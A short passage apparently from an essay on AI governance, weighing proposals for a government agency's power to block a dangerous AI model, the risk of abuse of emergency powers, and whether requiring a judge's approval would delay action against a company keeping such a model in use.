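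These replies are less convincing for the power to block a model, which Callander's agency would need. The formula also leaves out deliberate abuse. Winter and Bullock believe the Pentagon misused emergency and national security powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute, so they chose not to recommend broader emergency powers. But they concede that a government might need to take the same actions quickly in a real emergency. Requiring a judge's approval would make abuse harder, but it would also give a company with good lawyers time to keep a dangerous model in use.
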